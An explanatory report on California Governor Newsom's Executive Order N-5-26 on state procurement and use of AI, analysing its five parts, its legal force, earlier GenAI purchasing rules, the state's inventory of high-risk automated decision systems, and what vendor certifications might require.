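# California's Executive Order N-5-26 on Buying and Using Artificial Intelligence

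## What does Executive Order N-5-26 say, and what legal force does it have?

Executive Order N-5-26 is a directive on how California's state government buys and uses artificial intelligence (AI). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on March 30, 2026, and it took effect immediately. Most of it concerns procurement, which is how a government chooses suppliers and buys goods and services. Newsom asked state agencies to propose certifications, formal statements that companies would make about themselves when seeking state contracts, and to consider which companies the state should refuse to deal with. He also told the agencies to make more use of generative AI (GenAI), which produces text, images, video, audio or code, and to write guidance on marking AI-made images and video.

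The order drew notice mainly because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company based in San Francisco, over what the military could do with Anthropic's systems. After that dispute, earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a federal finding that a supplier threatens the security of government systems, and it can bar the supplier from federal contracts. Newsday led its report of the signing with the news that California would review the next designation itself and decide for itself whether to buy from the designated company.

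### What a governor's order can do

An executive order is a formal written instruction from the governor to the officials who work under him. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992), which concerned open meetings, repeats the office's 1980 analysis of the governor's power to issue such orders. According to that analysis, the power comes from the state constitution, which gives the governor the supreme executive power and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and from a statute under which he supervises all executive and ministerial officers. An order does not need to rest on a particular statute. But the governor may not legislate, so he cannot use an order to amend an existing law or qualify how it operates. An attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts, though the office based this limit on a 1909 California decision.

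Emergency orders have more legal force than ordinary executive orders like N-5-26. Under *Government Code section 8567*, as reproduced by Public.Law, orders that a governor makes under the state's emergency powers have "the force and effect of law" until the emergency ends. Newsom cited no emergency power in N-5-26, only his general authority under the constitution and statutes.

The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) and departments and offices under it must carry out the order. GovOps is one of 11 cabinet-level agencies that report to the governor, and it says it oversees 14 departments, boards and offices with more than 23,000 employees. They include the Department of General Services (DGS), which runs most state purchasing, and the California Department of Technology (CDT), which sets the state's technology policy. Public.Law's copy of *Government Code section 12803.2* also lists the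 Department of Human Resources (CalHR) and the Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) under GovOps. Both have smaller roles in the order.

The State Chief Information Security Officer (the state CISO) leads the Office of Information Security within CDT. The governor appoints the CISO and can remove them at will, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1242* (2019) analysis. The current CISO is Mike Marshall, whom Newsom chose to replace Vitaliy Panych, according to GovTech's *Agency Information Officer Is California's Next State CISO*. The governor's power to appoint and remove the CISO matters because the order makes this one official responsible for judging federal designations.

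### The five Parts

Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-5-26* opens with a page of recitals, which explain his reasons but contain no instructions. They mention his 2023 order on GenAI, N-12-23, and list dangers such as mass surveillance and civil rights violations. One recital gives the order's rationale, that procurement is among the most powerful tools governments have "to shape market behavior". The instructions follow in five numbered paragraphs, Part 1 to Part 5. Four of them set a 120-day deadline, which passed on July 28, 2026.

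| Part | Responsible body | What Newsom asked for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Certifications | DGS and CDT | Recommendations to the governor for new certifications | July 28, 2026 |
| 2. Federal designations | State CISO, then DGS and CDT | Review of new supply-chain risk designations; guidance to state buyers if one is improper | None |
| 3. Contractor responsibility | GovOps, consulting DGS and CDT | Recommendations to the governor for reforms | July 28, 2026 |
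| 4. State use of AI | GovOps, including CDT, ODI, DGS and CalHR | Six tasks, among them staff access to GenAI tools and a pilot website or app | July 28, 2026 |
| 5. Watermarking | CDT, with GovOps | Best-practice guidance for state departments | July 28, 2026 |

Part 1 is worded cautiously. DGS and CDT "shall submit recommendations" for certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting, and only where existing procurement law allows it. The certifications would cover a company's policies and safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias in AI models, and violations of civil rights and civil liberties. Newsom wrote of "allowing" companies to attest to and explain these safeguards. The text does not specify whether a company could decline and still win a contract.

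Only Part 2 works as a standing instruction. The state CISO "shall review" any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the CISO finds the designation improper, DGS and CDT "will jointly issue guidance" so that departments can easily keep buying from the company. These steps don't need further approval from the governor. The order doesn't define "improper" or set a deadline for the review. The CISO may also examine other changes in federal procurement but can only recommend responses to them.

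Part 3 concerns contractor responsibility, the legal test of whether a bidder is trustworthy and able enough to hold a public contract. GovOps was to recommend any reforms needed to keep the state from contracting with entities "judicially determined" to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. That wording requires a court ruling against the company, so an accusation or a bad press report would not count.

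In Part 4, Newsom ordered the agencies to act rather than only make proposals. They were to give employees access to vetted GenAI tools, share good practice through two existing bodies (the State Technology Council and the AI Community of Practice), update the State Digital Strategy and expand training. They were also to develop a pilot website or app that arranges government services by life event, such as losing a home in a disaster or starting a business, and a toolkit on data minimization, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a program needs. Some of these tasks are easy to check, for example by seeing whether the toolkit has been published. Others, such as to "facilitate" access or "leverage" a council, are worded so loosely that an agency could claim success after doing very little.

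Part 5 concerns watermarks, visible or hidden marks showing that AI made or altered an image or video. CDT was to issue "best practice guidance" on how departments should apply them, in line with two sections of the AI Transparency Act, a state law on disclosing AI-made content. The act's duties fall on large GenAI providers. Part 5 uses the act's standards for the state's own images and videos and adds no duty for companies.

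### The press release and the text

The governor's press release, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, describes the order in bolder terms than the order itself uses. It opens with the claim that the order will "raise the bar" for AI companies that want to do business with the state. Part 1 only requests ideas about what companies might attest to, and sets no standard that a company could fail to meet. The phrase "first-of-its-kind" does not appear in the order. The summary at the top of the release is about right in saying that Newsom acted "to explore stronger AI standards".

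The release also differs from the order in smaller ways. It says GovOps will draw up the plan for new contracting processes, while the order assigns the certifications to DGS and CDT. It says companies will meet "rigorous privacy and security standards", but Part 1 sets no security standard. It refers to AI companies, while Part 1 covers any entity seeking to do business with the state, "as applicable". The release omits Part 3, potentially the harshest of the five parts for a company that has lost in court. The governor's office accurately described the watermarking product as recommendations and best practices, though it added that they would be the first of their kind nationwide.

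Much of the commentary described the order's proposals as if they were already rules. In the full title of its client alert, *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes the order as "imposing" certification and compliance requirements on state contractors. Even the California Department of Technology (CDT), which has to carry out much of the order, describes it loosely. Its list of governors' orders on technology says that N-5-26 requires CDT and DGS to develop new procurement standards and vendor certifications, and gives the date of signing as March 20. Newsom later recalled the order as directing his administration "to ensure" that AI procurement protects civil rights, which is a fair statement of the aim, though Part 1 requires much less.

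### Whom it binds

Ropes & Gray, another law firm, called the order "legally modest" and noted that it places no binding requirements on AI companies. DGS and CDT make recommendations, and the governor then decides which, if any, to adopt and how. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) likewise distinguishes the order from a law that applies to everyone.

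Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) says that the order lacks the force of law. That is correct for companies and the public but could be misleading about state officials, because on the Attorney General's account an executive order is how a governor directs the officers below him. The director of DGS was therefore bound by the July deadline. Outsiders, however, cannot enforce the order. Its closing clause, a standard one, states that it creates no rights or benefits that anyone can enforce against the state, its agencies or its employees. A company that disagrees with the state CISO about a designation cannot sue under Part 2, and a civil liberties group cannot use Part 1 to make DGS produce its recommendations. If an agency is late, it is up to the governor to respond.

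Under Parts 1 and 3, the agencies send their recommendations to the governor. The order does not require anyone to publish them, so the public may not learn what the agencies proposed. It does require the agencies to publish the data minimization toolkit.

The order does not change existing contracts. Akin Gump describes it as forward-looking and notes that it does not direct agencies to re-examine them. A company would take on new duties only by signing a certification that the governor had adopted and an agency had included in its bid documents. Ropes & Gray points out that a company that misdescribed its safeguards could then face liability under existing law on false claims and contracting fraud. Newsom would need the Legislature if reforming the contractor responsibility rules required amending a statute.

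The order applies to the state's executive departments and agencies. The California Department of Technology applies its own security oversight standard to a similar group of state agencies, departments, divisions, bureaus, boards and commissions. The order does not cover cities, counties or courts, although Newsday noted that city governments and state courts were using more AI. A city could copy a state certification, but N-5-26 does not require it to. It is less clear whether the order covers offices under separately elected officials, such as the Attorney General, because it does not mention them and the governor has less control over them. For example, *Frequently Asked Questions about California's Executive Branch* (Micheli, 2023) notes that a governor can reorganize the functions of executive agencies, but not the functions of agencies run by elected officers.

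### What happens when Newsom leaves

Newsom cannot serve a third term, and a new governor will take office on January 4, 2027, the Monday after January 1. The order has no expiry date and no clause tying it to his time in office, so it stays in force until a later governor rescinds or replaces it. CDT's list is consistent with this, since it still includes technology orders from earlier governors going back to 1999, such as one on peer-to-peer file sharing on state computers. However, an order's presence on the list does not prove that anyone still follows it.

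An executive order can remain in force after a governor leaves office without binding the next governor. Californians argued about this when Governor Jerry Brown issued an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions to a target level by 2030, more than a decade after he was due to leave. CalWatchdog's *Legislature challenges legality of Brown's greenhouse gas emissions order* (2016) asked how he could impose conditions on future governors and Legislatures beyond those already in statute. The problem is milder for N-5-26 because nearly everything in it was due during Newsom's term. The main exception is the review of federal designations in Part 2, which remains in effect under a successor, who can cancel it with a signature.

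That successor is Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, who beat the Republican Steve Hilton on November 3, 2026. Kuang (2026), in *It's official*, thought the state was unlikely to depart much from Newsom's policies under Becerra, including in its disputes with the Trump administration. Becerra does not appear to have spoken about N-5-26. On its AI page, *Artificial Intelligence*, his campaign does not mention the order but promises an independent audit of every AI system that a state agency deploys. That would go well beyond Part 1, under which companies would describe their own safeguards.

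Becerra's other remarks concern a later order. On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked for recommendations on stronger safety laws for developers of the most capable AI models. It mentions N-5-26 in a recital but changes none of its Parts. It also gives GovOps deadlines in May and December 2027, well into Becerra's term, but these are for duties that already exist in statute, whereas no statute requires the certifications in N-5-26. On the day Newsom signed the September order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that Becerra, then a candidate, had backed no firm AI safety policies. By November he was firmer. In a statement responding to the recommendations, which the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) reprints, he said that AI companies "do not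 get to grade their own safety". He was talking about AI developers in general, not state suppliers, so this was probably not a judgment on Part 1. Still, a governor who holds that view may not be content with certifications that companies write for themselves.

On December 1, Newsom said that he would sign another executive order the following week to let agencies start preparing for AI safety bills that the Legislature has yet to pass. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that Newsom bristled when asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, and replied that he was doing his job leading his own. Becerra could change what N-5-26 does without repealing it, either by leaving any certifications unadopted or by appointing a state CISO who takes a different view of federal designations.

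## What rules already governed the state's AI purchases, and did they work?

N-5-26 added to rules that California had been adopting since 2023. Most of those earlier rules cover only generative AI and apply when a department buys it. A separate law requires the state to list the software that helps it make serious decisions about people, whether or not that software is generative. Critics say the purchasing rules are too slow and the list has left out systems that clearly belong on it.

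### The 2023 order and what followed

Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on September 6, 2023. The order (State of California, *Executive order*) is firmer than N-5-26, which mostly asks for recommendations. The earlier order told agencies to issue purchasing guidelines by January 2024 and to update the state's project approval, procurement and contract terms by January 2025. It also gave every department under Newsom 60 days to send CDT a list of its high-risk uses of GenAI. CDT had until March 2024 to set up test environments, known as sandboxes, and departments were to consider pilot projects by that July.

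The guidelines came out in March 2024, two months late. They distinguish intentional purchases, where a department sets out to buy GenAI, from incidental ones, where GenAI is part of another product (State of California, 2024). Incidental purchases are harder to police because an update can add GenAI features to software a department already uses. The agencies called the guidelines interim and promised a final policy in 2025. At this stage, a department had to consult CDT on every GenAI purchase, regardless of risk.

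The California Department of Technology issued the final policy in February 2025 as section 4986 of the State Administrative Manual, the rulebook for state departments. *Technology Letter 25-01*, which the department used to issue the policy, cites both N-12-23 and Senate Bill 896, the GenAI Accountability Act. Some of the duties are now in statute, so a later governor could not remove those just by rescinding the 2023 order. The California Department of General Services gave departments until March 20, 2025, to implement the new purchasing procedures.

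Departments also have to complete a risk assessment form, numbered SIMM 5305-F in the Statewide Information Management Manual. CDT first issued the form in January 2024 and had revised it three times by August 2025. The August version, California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), added a line where each department's chief information officer (CIO) confirms that its labor relations officer has reviewed the form.

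### Buying a benefits chatbot in March 2026

In March 2026, a state department that wanted a chatbot to answer the public's questions about benefits would first have needed to work out whether the product counted as GenAI. The 2024 guidelines do not treat every chatbot as generative, so one that only picked from prewritten answers would probably have fallen outside the GenAI rules.

If the chatbot was generative, purchasing staff would need the CIO to confirm that the purchase could go ahead. The California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300* (2025), part of the State Contracting Manual, requires this confirmation before staff invite bids, but an email is enough.

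**Vendor disclosure.** The invitation to bid must include a GenAI clause that staff may not reword. A bidder must notify the state in writing if it would supply GenAI as part of the purchase, as it would here, or use GenAI for work that "materially impacts" a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. The State Administrative Manual's examples of such work include using GenAI to write source code, examine non-public data or draft reports that no human reviews.

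A bidder that fails to disclose GenAI risks disqualification, and the state may reject a bid that is too risky. Officials from CDT and DGS told vendors that they would not use the disclosure form itself to disqualify anyone, according to Government Technology. So a company should be safer disclosing GenAI than hiding it. If the department were buying something else, such as a call-center service, and a bidder unexpectedly disclosed GenAI, staff would have to pause the purchase while they assessed the tool, according to the State of California's *What to do if you unexpectedly discovered GenAI during procurement*.

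**Risk level.** The CIO completes Part 1 of the risk form before the department awards the contract, naming the vendor, the model and its version, and describing what the chatbot would do. The information security officer rates how much harm would follow if someone leaked or altered the data, or if the system went down. A table in the form then classifies the product as low, moderate or high risk, based on the highest level that fits any aspect of it.

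The examples of moderate risk include chatbots. But any system that processes personal or confidential data is high-risk, and names and telephone numbers count as personal information on the form. A chatbot that explained the general rules for unemployment benefits would therefore be moderate-risk, while one that looked up a claimant's own case would be high-risk. The moderate examples also include assessing whether someone qualifies for housing or income assistance. A tool that did this would almost always handle applicants' personal data, so it should be classified as high-risk, but the example could mislead a CIO who reads it quickly.

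Although there are three levels, the written rules treat moderate and high risk almost alike.

| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Grammar correction, summaries, spam filters | Chatbots, coding assistants | Systems that process personal or confidential data or inform safety decisions |
| Risk form | Part 1 | Parts 1 and 2 | Parts 1 and 2 |
| CDT consultation | Optional, unless CDT insists | Required before award | Required before award |
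| Special contract terms | Not required | Required, chosen case by case | Required, chosen case by case |
| Checks on the vendor's security, privacy and bias practices | Not required by the GenAI policy | Required | Required |
| Department's inventory of high-risk GenAI | No | No | Yes |

**CDT consultation.** The department sends its completed form to CDT at every risk level. If the risk is low, it can then proceed with the purchase, and since October 2025 it has been able to use a shorter form for common office tools. If the risk is moderate or high, it must consult CDT before awarding the contract. The State of California's *3. For moderate- and high-risk* sets no time limit for this consultation. The wait depends on how complex the case is and on the information the department provides. CDT can recommend conditions, and the department must resubmit its papers if the product's terms, scope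 or complexity later change.

Part 2 of the form lists minimum safeguards. The department must keep all data in the United States, opt out of letting the vendor train commercial models on its data, and be able to provide the same service if the chatbot fails. A person must also verify the chatbot's output. Staff probably could not check each answer from a live chatbot before a claimant reads it. The form's sample safeguards include a set of validated answers to common questions, which may be the nearest practical equivalent.

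The department must also check how the vendor reduces bias and get documentation of where its training data came from. So California required departments to examine some suppliers' bias practices before Newsom asked for certifications in Part 1 of N-5-26. Before it starts using the chatbot, the department should also ask its labor relations office whether it must notify the unions or bargain with them, according to the State of California's *3. Continue procurement process*.

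**Sandbox test.** If the department runs an early trial of the chatbot, called a proof of concept, it must use a sandbox that CDT has approved and only public data. It must also look for problems such as bias, poor data and invented answers. The State Administrative Manual does not clearly require such a trial before a department buys a finished product, but the 2024 guidelines told departments to test GenAI adequately before putting it into production.

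**Notice to the public.** Whatever the risk level, a department that uses GenAI to communicate directly with people about services and benefits must include a disclaimer, according to Public.Law's copy of *Government Code section 11549.66*. The disclaimer must stay prominent throughout a chatbot conversation and come at the start and end of audio. The same section, reproduced in part in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025), also requires the department to explain how to reach a human employee. The State Administrative Manual adds that people must be able to opt out of GenAI and speak to a real person.

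Once the contract is in place, a contract manager has to keep checking the chatbot's output for errors and bias. Staff also record the purchase in the state's contract database with "GenAI" at the start of its description. But the completed risk form is confidential, so outsiders can't easily find out how a department rated its chatbot, or whether CDT's consultations have stopped or improved many purchases.

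### An inventory that found nothing

Assembly Bill 302, which Newsom signed in October 2023, covers older statistical tools that the GenAI rules do not, such as those that help the state decide how closely to supervise someone on parole. It requires CDT to compile an inventory of every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose, and to report to the Legislature each year. A system counts as high-risk if it assists or replaces human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The law's examples are decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

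The first inventory, in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), listed no high-risk systems. The department had contacted 204 agencies, and 198 responded. The report gave fraud detection as an example of what automated systems do well. But the Employment Development Department was known to have used an automated system to detect fraud, and that system paused benefits for 600,000 Californians between Christmas and New Year's in 2020, according to a Legislative Analyst's Office report. The state prison system had also reported using software to predict people's behavior after release.

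In May 2025 CalMatters asked Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, whether the algorithms at these two departments qualified. He replied that it was up to agencies to interpret the law. According to CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government*, Porat said CDT did not know which algorithms agencies were using and had only passed on what they told it. Even when an agency had a contract for a system, he said, CDT did not know whether or how the agency used it. The count of zero therefore meant only that no agency had declared a system.

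CDT's second report, published in June 2026, gave a very different answer. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use:

- **COMPAS**, at the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation (CDCR), uses a 74-question interview to recommend rehabilitation programs for people in prison.
- **The California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA)**, also at CDCR, uses age, gender and criminal record to predict whether someone will face a felony arrest within three years of release on parole. CDCR excludes people with the top score, 5, from its community reentry programs and supervises them more closely on parole.
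- **The Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System**, CDCR's third, recommends how severely to respond to a parole violation and whether to discharge someone from parole.
- **Proctorio**, at the California State University (CSU), flags possible cheating in remote exams.
- **Turnitin's AI detector**, also at CSU, estimates whether AI wrote a student's work. CSU told CDT that outside studies had found false positives, especially for non-native English writing.
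- **Thomson Reuters' fraud detection system**, at EDD, scores unemployment claims for risk. Staff use the results to decide when to ask a claimant for more information.

The inventory has two more entries. The Department of Cannabis Control is developing a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checks whether packaging might appeal to children. One CSU campus tried a customized GPT for screening job applicants but dropped it in October 2025.

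Agencies had been using some of the six systems for years. *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by KPBS, reports that COMPAS had been in use for at least a decade. The first inventory should therefore have included it. CDT attributed the longer list to a more thorough review, in which it met with agencies and asked about their systems.

That explanation is only partly convincing. CDT says it interviewed the agencies that had already declared a high-risk system. Six of them withdrew seven systems with CDT's agreement, including traffic research software and a Department of Finance tool for analyzing bills. About 165 other agencies declared nothing. CDT gave agencies a chance to respond late but describes no interviews with those that had reported no systems. Such a review can remove systems that didn't need to be declared, but it is poorly suited to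 finding undeclared ones, which was the problem with the first inventory. CDCR and EDD presumably declared their systems before the interviews began, perhaps because the press had already asked about them.

The new report also leaves out Poppy, the state's AI assistant for employees, and CSU's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT, as KPBS noted. These omissions are easier to defend, because a tool for drafting documents does not by itself help decide anyone's benefits or parole, although staff could use it that way. In a July commentary in CalMatters (2026), critics who had requested CDT's survey data argued that transparency rules fail even to let the public know what the government is doing. That goes a little too far, since the second inventory contains useful details about how each system affects people and how they can contest the results. But the state provided those details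 only on its second attempt, after critical press coverage.

### Too slow for minor uses?

Daniel Kim, a former director of DGS, makes the opposite complaint in *California's AI Executive Order Is a Good Start*. He calls the 2023 order right for its time but argues that the resulting process does not weigh risk properly. He writes that contracts trigger the disclosure rules even where AI plays no meaningful role, and that routine low-risk uses wait for months alongside high-stakes proposals. He relies on what CIOs and procurement officials have told him, including one CIO who said that AI agents could cut months of code development to hours. Kim gives no figures on waiting times, and he now works on procurement at a private firm, the Weideman Group.

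The written rules support his point about disclosure. The clause goes into every written solicitation, whatever the contract's value. The material impact test applies when a vendor uses GenAI to do its work, but not when GenAI is part of the product, so vendors could have to disclose even a minor GenAI feature. The threat of disqualification also gives vendors a reason to disclose too much. The State Administrative Manual's risk assessment requirement is so broad that it has to list exemptions for staplers, mops and buckets. In November 2025 CDT clarified the wording of one exemption, according to the California Department of General Services' *November 2025 Revision Summary* (2025), which records no wider change to the procurement section.

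The complaint about waiting fits the 2024 guidelines better than the rules of March 2026. By then, a department no longer had to consult the California Department of Technology (CDT) on a purchase it rated low-risk, unless CDT required it. When CDT introduced a short form for office tools, its *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025) confirmed that a department could proceed with the purchase once it had submitted the form.

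Still, a use that Kim considers low-risk may rank higher on the state's form. Coding assistants are among the examples of moderate risk, so the tools the CIO wanted would need a full consultation. A tool that summarized letters from the public could be high-risk just because the letters contained names. If cases like these are causing the delays, processing forms faster would only partly fix them, and CDT would also need to change how it rates risk.

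The evidence that the state missed serious systems is stronger than Kim's evidence of delay, because CDT's second inventory contradicts its first. But both complaints can be right, since they concern different rules. A purchase goes through the risk assessment because it involves GenAI, and its likely effect on people matters only afterwards, when the CIO rates the risk. CDT describes none of the six systems in use as generative, so the GenAI rules, even if followed perfectly, would not have required a risk assessment for COMPAS or EDD's fraud scores. The only inventory entry that mentions a GenAI risk assessment is the one for the cannabis packaging checker, which was still in development.

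People's ability to contest automated decisions varies within the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation (CDCR). Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires access to human review for anyone who contests an outcome that GenAI helped produce. But CDCR cannot change an automated California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) score, which can keep someone out of a reentry program. To appeal a score, the person must go to the county that reported their criminal history.

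Kim also wants joint testing and regular audits, and would separate AI that influences decisions about residents from AI that speeds up internal work. If the state applied that distinction to all its decision software, it could spend less time on coding assistants and more on parole scores. Senate Bill 1248 would have regulated AI according to its consequences by stopping state employees from basing decisions solely on automated systems, but it died in the appropriations process in May 2026. None of the tasks in N-5-26 concerns the inventory either, so agencies still decide which of their systems to declare.

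## What would companies have to certify before selling to the state?

Companies have nothing new to certify so far. Part 1 could lead to a form on which companies explain how they prevent misuse of their technology, but as of early December 2026 the state does not appear to have published one. With such a form, sellers would do some of the explaining that departments now do in the GenAI risk assessment.

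### How firm is the wording?

The Governor of California asked for certifications "allowing entities" to attest to and explain their safeguards. "Allowing" is the hardest word to interpret, because a company needs no permission to describe its own policies. DLA Piper's *California Governor issues Executive Order on AI procurement standards* (2026), a law firm's alert, treats "allowing" as "requiring" and says sellers would have to attest.

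Read literally, Part 1 would let the state make the certification optional, perhaps by giving extra points to bidders who certify. But state buyers often use "certification" for a form that bidders have to return. For example, the San Francisco Bay Conservation and Development Commission (BCDC), a state agency, included a *Required Attachment Check List* (2026) in a bid packet. The list warns that a proposal is responsive, meaning that it supplies what the buyer asked for, only if it includes every required attachment. If DGS added an AI certification to lists like this one, bidders would in practice have to certify, despite the word "allowing" in Part 1.

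Even if the governor adopts a certification, the phrase "may be incorporated" leaves open which contracts the certification would cover. Part 1 sets no minimum contract value and does not specify whether a company would certify once a year, with every bid or only on large purchases.

The phrase "where consistent with existing procurement statutes and regulations" lets the agencies recommend a new question for bidders only if it doesn't conflict with the state's rules for choosing a winning bid.

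The phrase "as applicable" comes right after the words about misuse of a company's technologies. It could exempt a whole company, one of its products or one of the listed subjects. State bid forms already use similar wording. For example, BCDC's checklist has "if applicable" beside one certification, so bidders can leave that certification out if it doesn't apply to them.

### The three subjects

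Newsom named three subjects, but the phrase "including but not limited to" lets DGS and CDT propose more. Privacy would be an obvious addition, since Part 1 covers it only indirectly, through unlawful surveillance.

Newsom's examples of **illegal content** are child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. The developer of an image generator could describe how it removes such material from its training data, blocks requests for it and reports users who keep trying. It could attach its terms of use and a count of blocked requests. Test results would be harder to provide for child abuse material, because a tester who got the model to produce it might be committing a crime. A company that hosts other people's files could say more about how quickly it takes such material down.

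The order does not define "illegal content" or specify which jurisdiction's laws apply. Few people would dispute the two examples, but because they are introduced with "such as", the term could also include pirated films or instructions for fraud. "Exploitation" is an odd word for content, since people normally speak of exploiting a person. It might mean making money from the material or training a model on it.

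On **bias**, Part 1 covers the use of models that "display harmful bias or lack governance to reduce the risk" of it. A company could supply error rates for different groups of people, records of where its training data came from and the name of someone with authority to stop a release. Because of the "or", good governance would not be enough if the model still displayed harmful bias. Most models work better for some groups than for others, so compliance depends heavily on what counts as "harmful", and the order gives no measure or threshold for that.

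DGS and CDT would probably find it easier to ask about governance, since a company can show that it has a procedure. Morgan Lewis expects the requirements to focus on risk management, including governance frameworks for bias, safety and transparency. In the press release, the Governor describes a stricter test, referring to models that "display bias or lack technology to prevent such bias". This wording omits "harmful" and refers to technology instead of governance. Few companies could honestly certify that they have technology that prevents bias.

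Part 1 refers to "models" without limiting them to generative ones, so it could cover products that the GenAI rules don't, such as the Thomson Reuters system that scores unemployment claims for fraud. The company might have to explain how it checks those scores for bias the next time it bids for or renews a contract.

The subject of **civil rights and civil liberties** is the broadest. It takes in free speech, voting, human autonomy and protections against unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance. The evidence would depend on the product:

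- A chatbot company could show how it stops its product from giving voters the wrong polling date.
- A company that sells face recognition could describe which customers it turns away, and whether a person has to confirm a match before the police detain anyone.
- A company that holds personal data could explain when it hands data to the authorities.

The word "unlawful" narrows the last group of protections considerably, because a company that helps the police with lawful surveillance would have nothing to explain. Free speech is harder to apply because the constitutional guarantee mainly restrains governments, so it is unclear what a private company would have to do to violate it. A company might even have to defend a strict filter as a limit on speech after describing it as a safeguard against illegal content. "Human autonomy" has no settled legal meaning. It could mean that a product must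 not manipulate people, or that people must be able to refuse an automated decision.

The order also leaves unclear whose misuse a company should prevent. "Their technologies" is not limited to the product the state is buying, so a large company that sells the state spreadsheet software might have to explain the image generator it sells to other customers. The state could also misuse a product, for example by searching a benefits chatbot's logs for people to detain. A seller could design the product to keep fewer logs, but it could hardly certify how a department will use it.

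### Pudding suppliers and resellers

Wiley's *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026), another law firm's alert, points out that Part 1 "is not limited only to AI vendors". The word "models" appears only under bias. But California buys many things that have nothing to do with AI. The California Department of General Services' *Meeting Recap* (2026) for May 14, from a meeting with state buyers, lists upcoming purchases of de-icing road salt, a bulldozer, and pudding and gelatin. The phrase "as applicable" presumably means that suppliers of such goods wouldn't have to write a policy on voting rights.

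Other cases would be less obvious. At the same meeting, DGS reported that it was evaluating bids for unarmed security guards and temporary health care staff. A guard company might use face recognition cameras, and a staffing agency might use software to rank applicants. Both could use AI in ways that affect civil rights, even though they don't sell it to the state.

The California Department of General Services could use the disclosure clause it already requires in every written solicitation to decide which bidders must certify. Only bidders that disclosed generative AI would have to complete the certification. This would be simple for buyers and would exempt most suppliers of ordinary goods, but it would also exempt non-generative systems such as fraud-scoring tools.

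Certification would be harder for resellers, which sell the state technology they did not make. The disclosure wording in the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) includes GenAI "from third parties", so a reseller must disclose a model even if another company built it, but disclosing that model is much easier than vouching for it.

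Part 1 covers a company's own policies and technologies. A reseller could truthfully describe whom it sells to and how it handles complaints, and it could attach documents from the developer. As DLA Piper notes, a California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of large AI models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Those documents mainly concern catastrophic risks, so they would be of limited use for questions about bias or intimate images. The reseller could not honestly attest to what was in the training data unless the developer had told it. DGS could solve this by having the developer sign a separate statement, although a large developer might not bother for a small sale.

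### What bidders already sign

California companies are used to signing certifications. BCDC's packet includes a certification sheet, standard contractor certification clauses and a bidder declaration. The closest precedent for Part 1 is a certification on civil rights laws.

Public.Law's *Public Contract Code section 2010* requires anyone who bids for or renews a state contract worth $100,000 or more to make three certifications under penalty of perjury. Bidders must certify that they comply with the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by businesses, and with the Fair Employment and Housing Act. They must also certify that they do not use any policy they have against a nation or people recognized by the United States to discriminate in violation of either act. The section names Israel as an example.

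The California Legislature added the section in 2016, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. In the bill, the Legislature said it intended to keep taxpayer funds from supporting discrimination against individuals.

A bidder signs a form like the California Department of General Services' *California Civil Rights Laws Attachment* (2017), which restates the law. The Department of General Services' *California Civil Rights Laws Certification for PCC 2010*, a page of the state's contracting manual, requires the certification for every method of purchase, including contracts awarded without competition. A supplier must certify again whenever a department extends the contract or adds money to it. The manual page lists only the part about nations and peoples, so a form written from that page alone would omit the two general promises to obey civil rights law, which make up most of the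 certification.

A company with a large state contract has therefore already certified that it does not discriminate unlawfully. Part 1 would add questions about its products and what other people do with them. The company would also have to provide an explanation, whereas section 2010 requires only a signature.

Public.Law's *Government Code section 12990*, an older precedent, lets the state require an employer to submit its nondiscrimination program for "approval and certification" before becoming a contractor, and to report on its compliance afterward. The state does the certifying under that law, but Part 1 does not provide for anyone to approve what a company writes, so a company's certification may not show that its product is safe.

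The California Department of General Services (DGS) has meanwhile been trying to reduce the paperwork. Its *Meeting Recap* (2026) for February 19 describes a project to merge required bidder documents, such as the one under the Darfur Contracting Act, which concerns companies with business in Sudan. DGS was considering either moving them into the general contract terms or combining them into one document with a single signature. By May the project was nearly complete.

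Standard terms would work for a promise but leave no space for a company to explain its safeguards. The California Department of General Services (DGS) would need a separate form for that, and it has already tried one for AI. In June 2024, its *Procurement Guidance for all LPA Purchases* (2024) told buyers who invited offers under the state's standing purchase agreements to collect a completed GenAI factsheet from each seller. DGS abolished the factsheet in 2025. In February of that year, the California Department of Technology added sections on safeguards and types of data to the risk form that departments fill in, according to its *SIMM Revision Summary February 2025* (2025). Part 1 would partly reverse this shift from a form completed by sellers to one completed by departments.

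### When a new certification needs a new law

The Legislature enacted Section 2010, and some new certifications still come through legislation. In February 2026 DGS was following Senate Bill 1245, which proposed a certification on human trafficking and would have given contracting departments several new duties.

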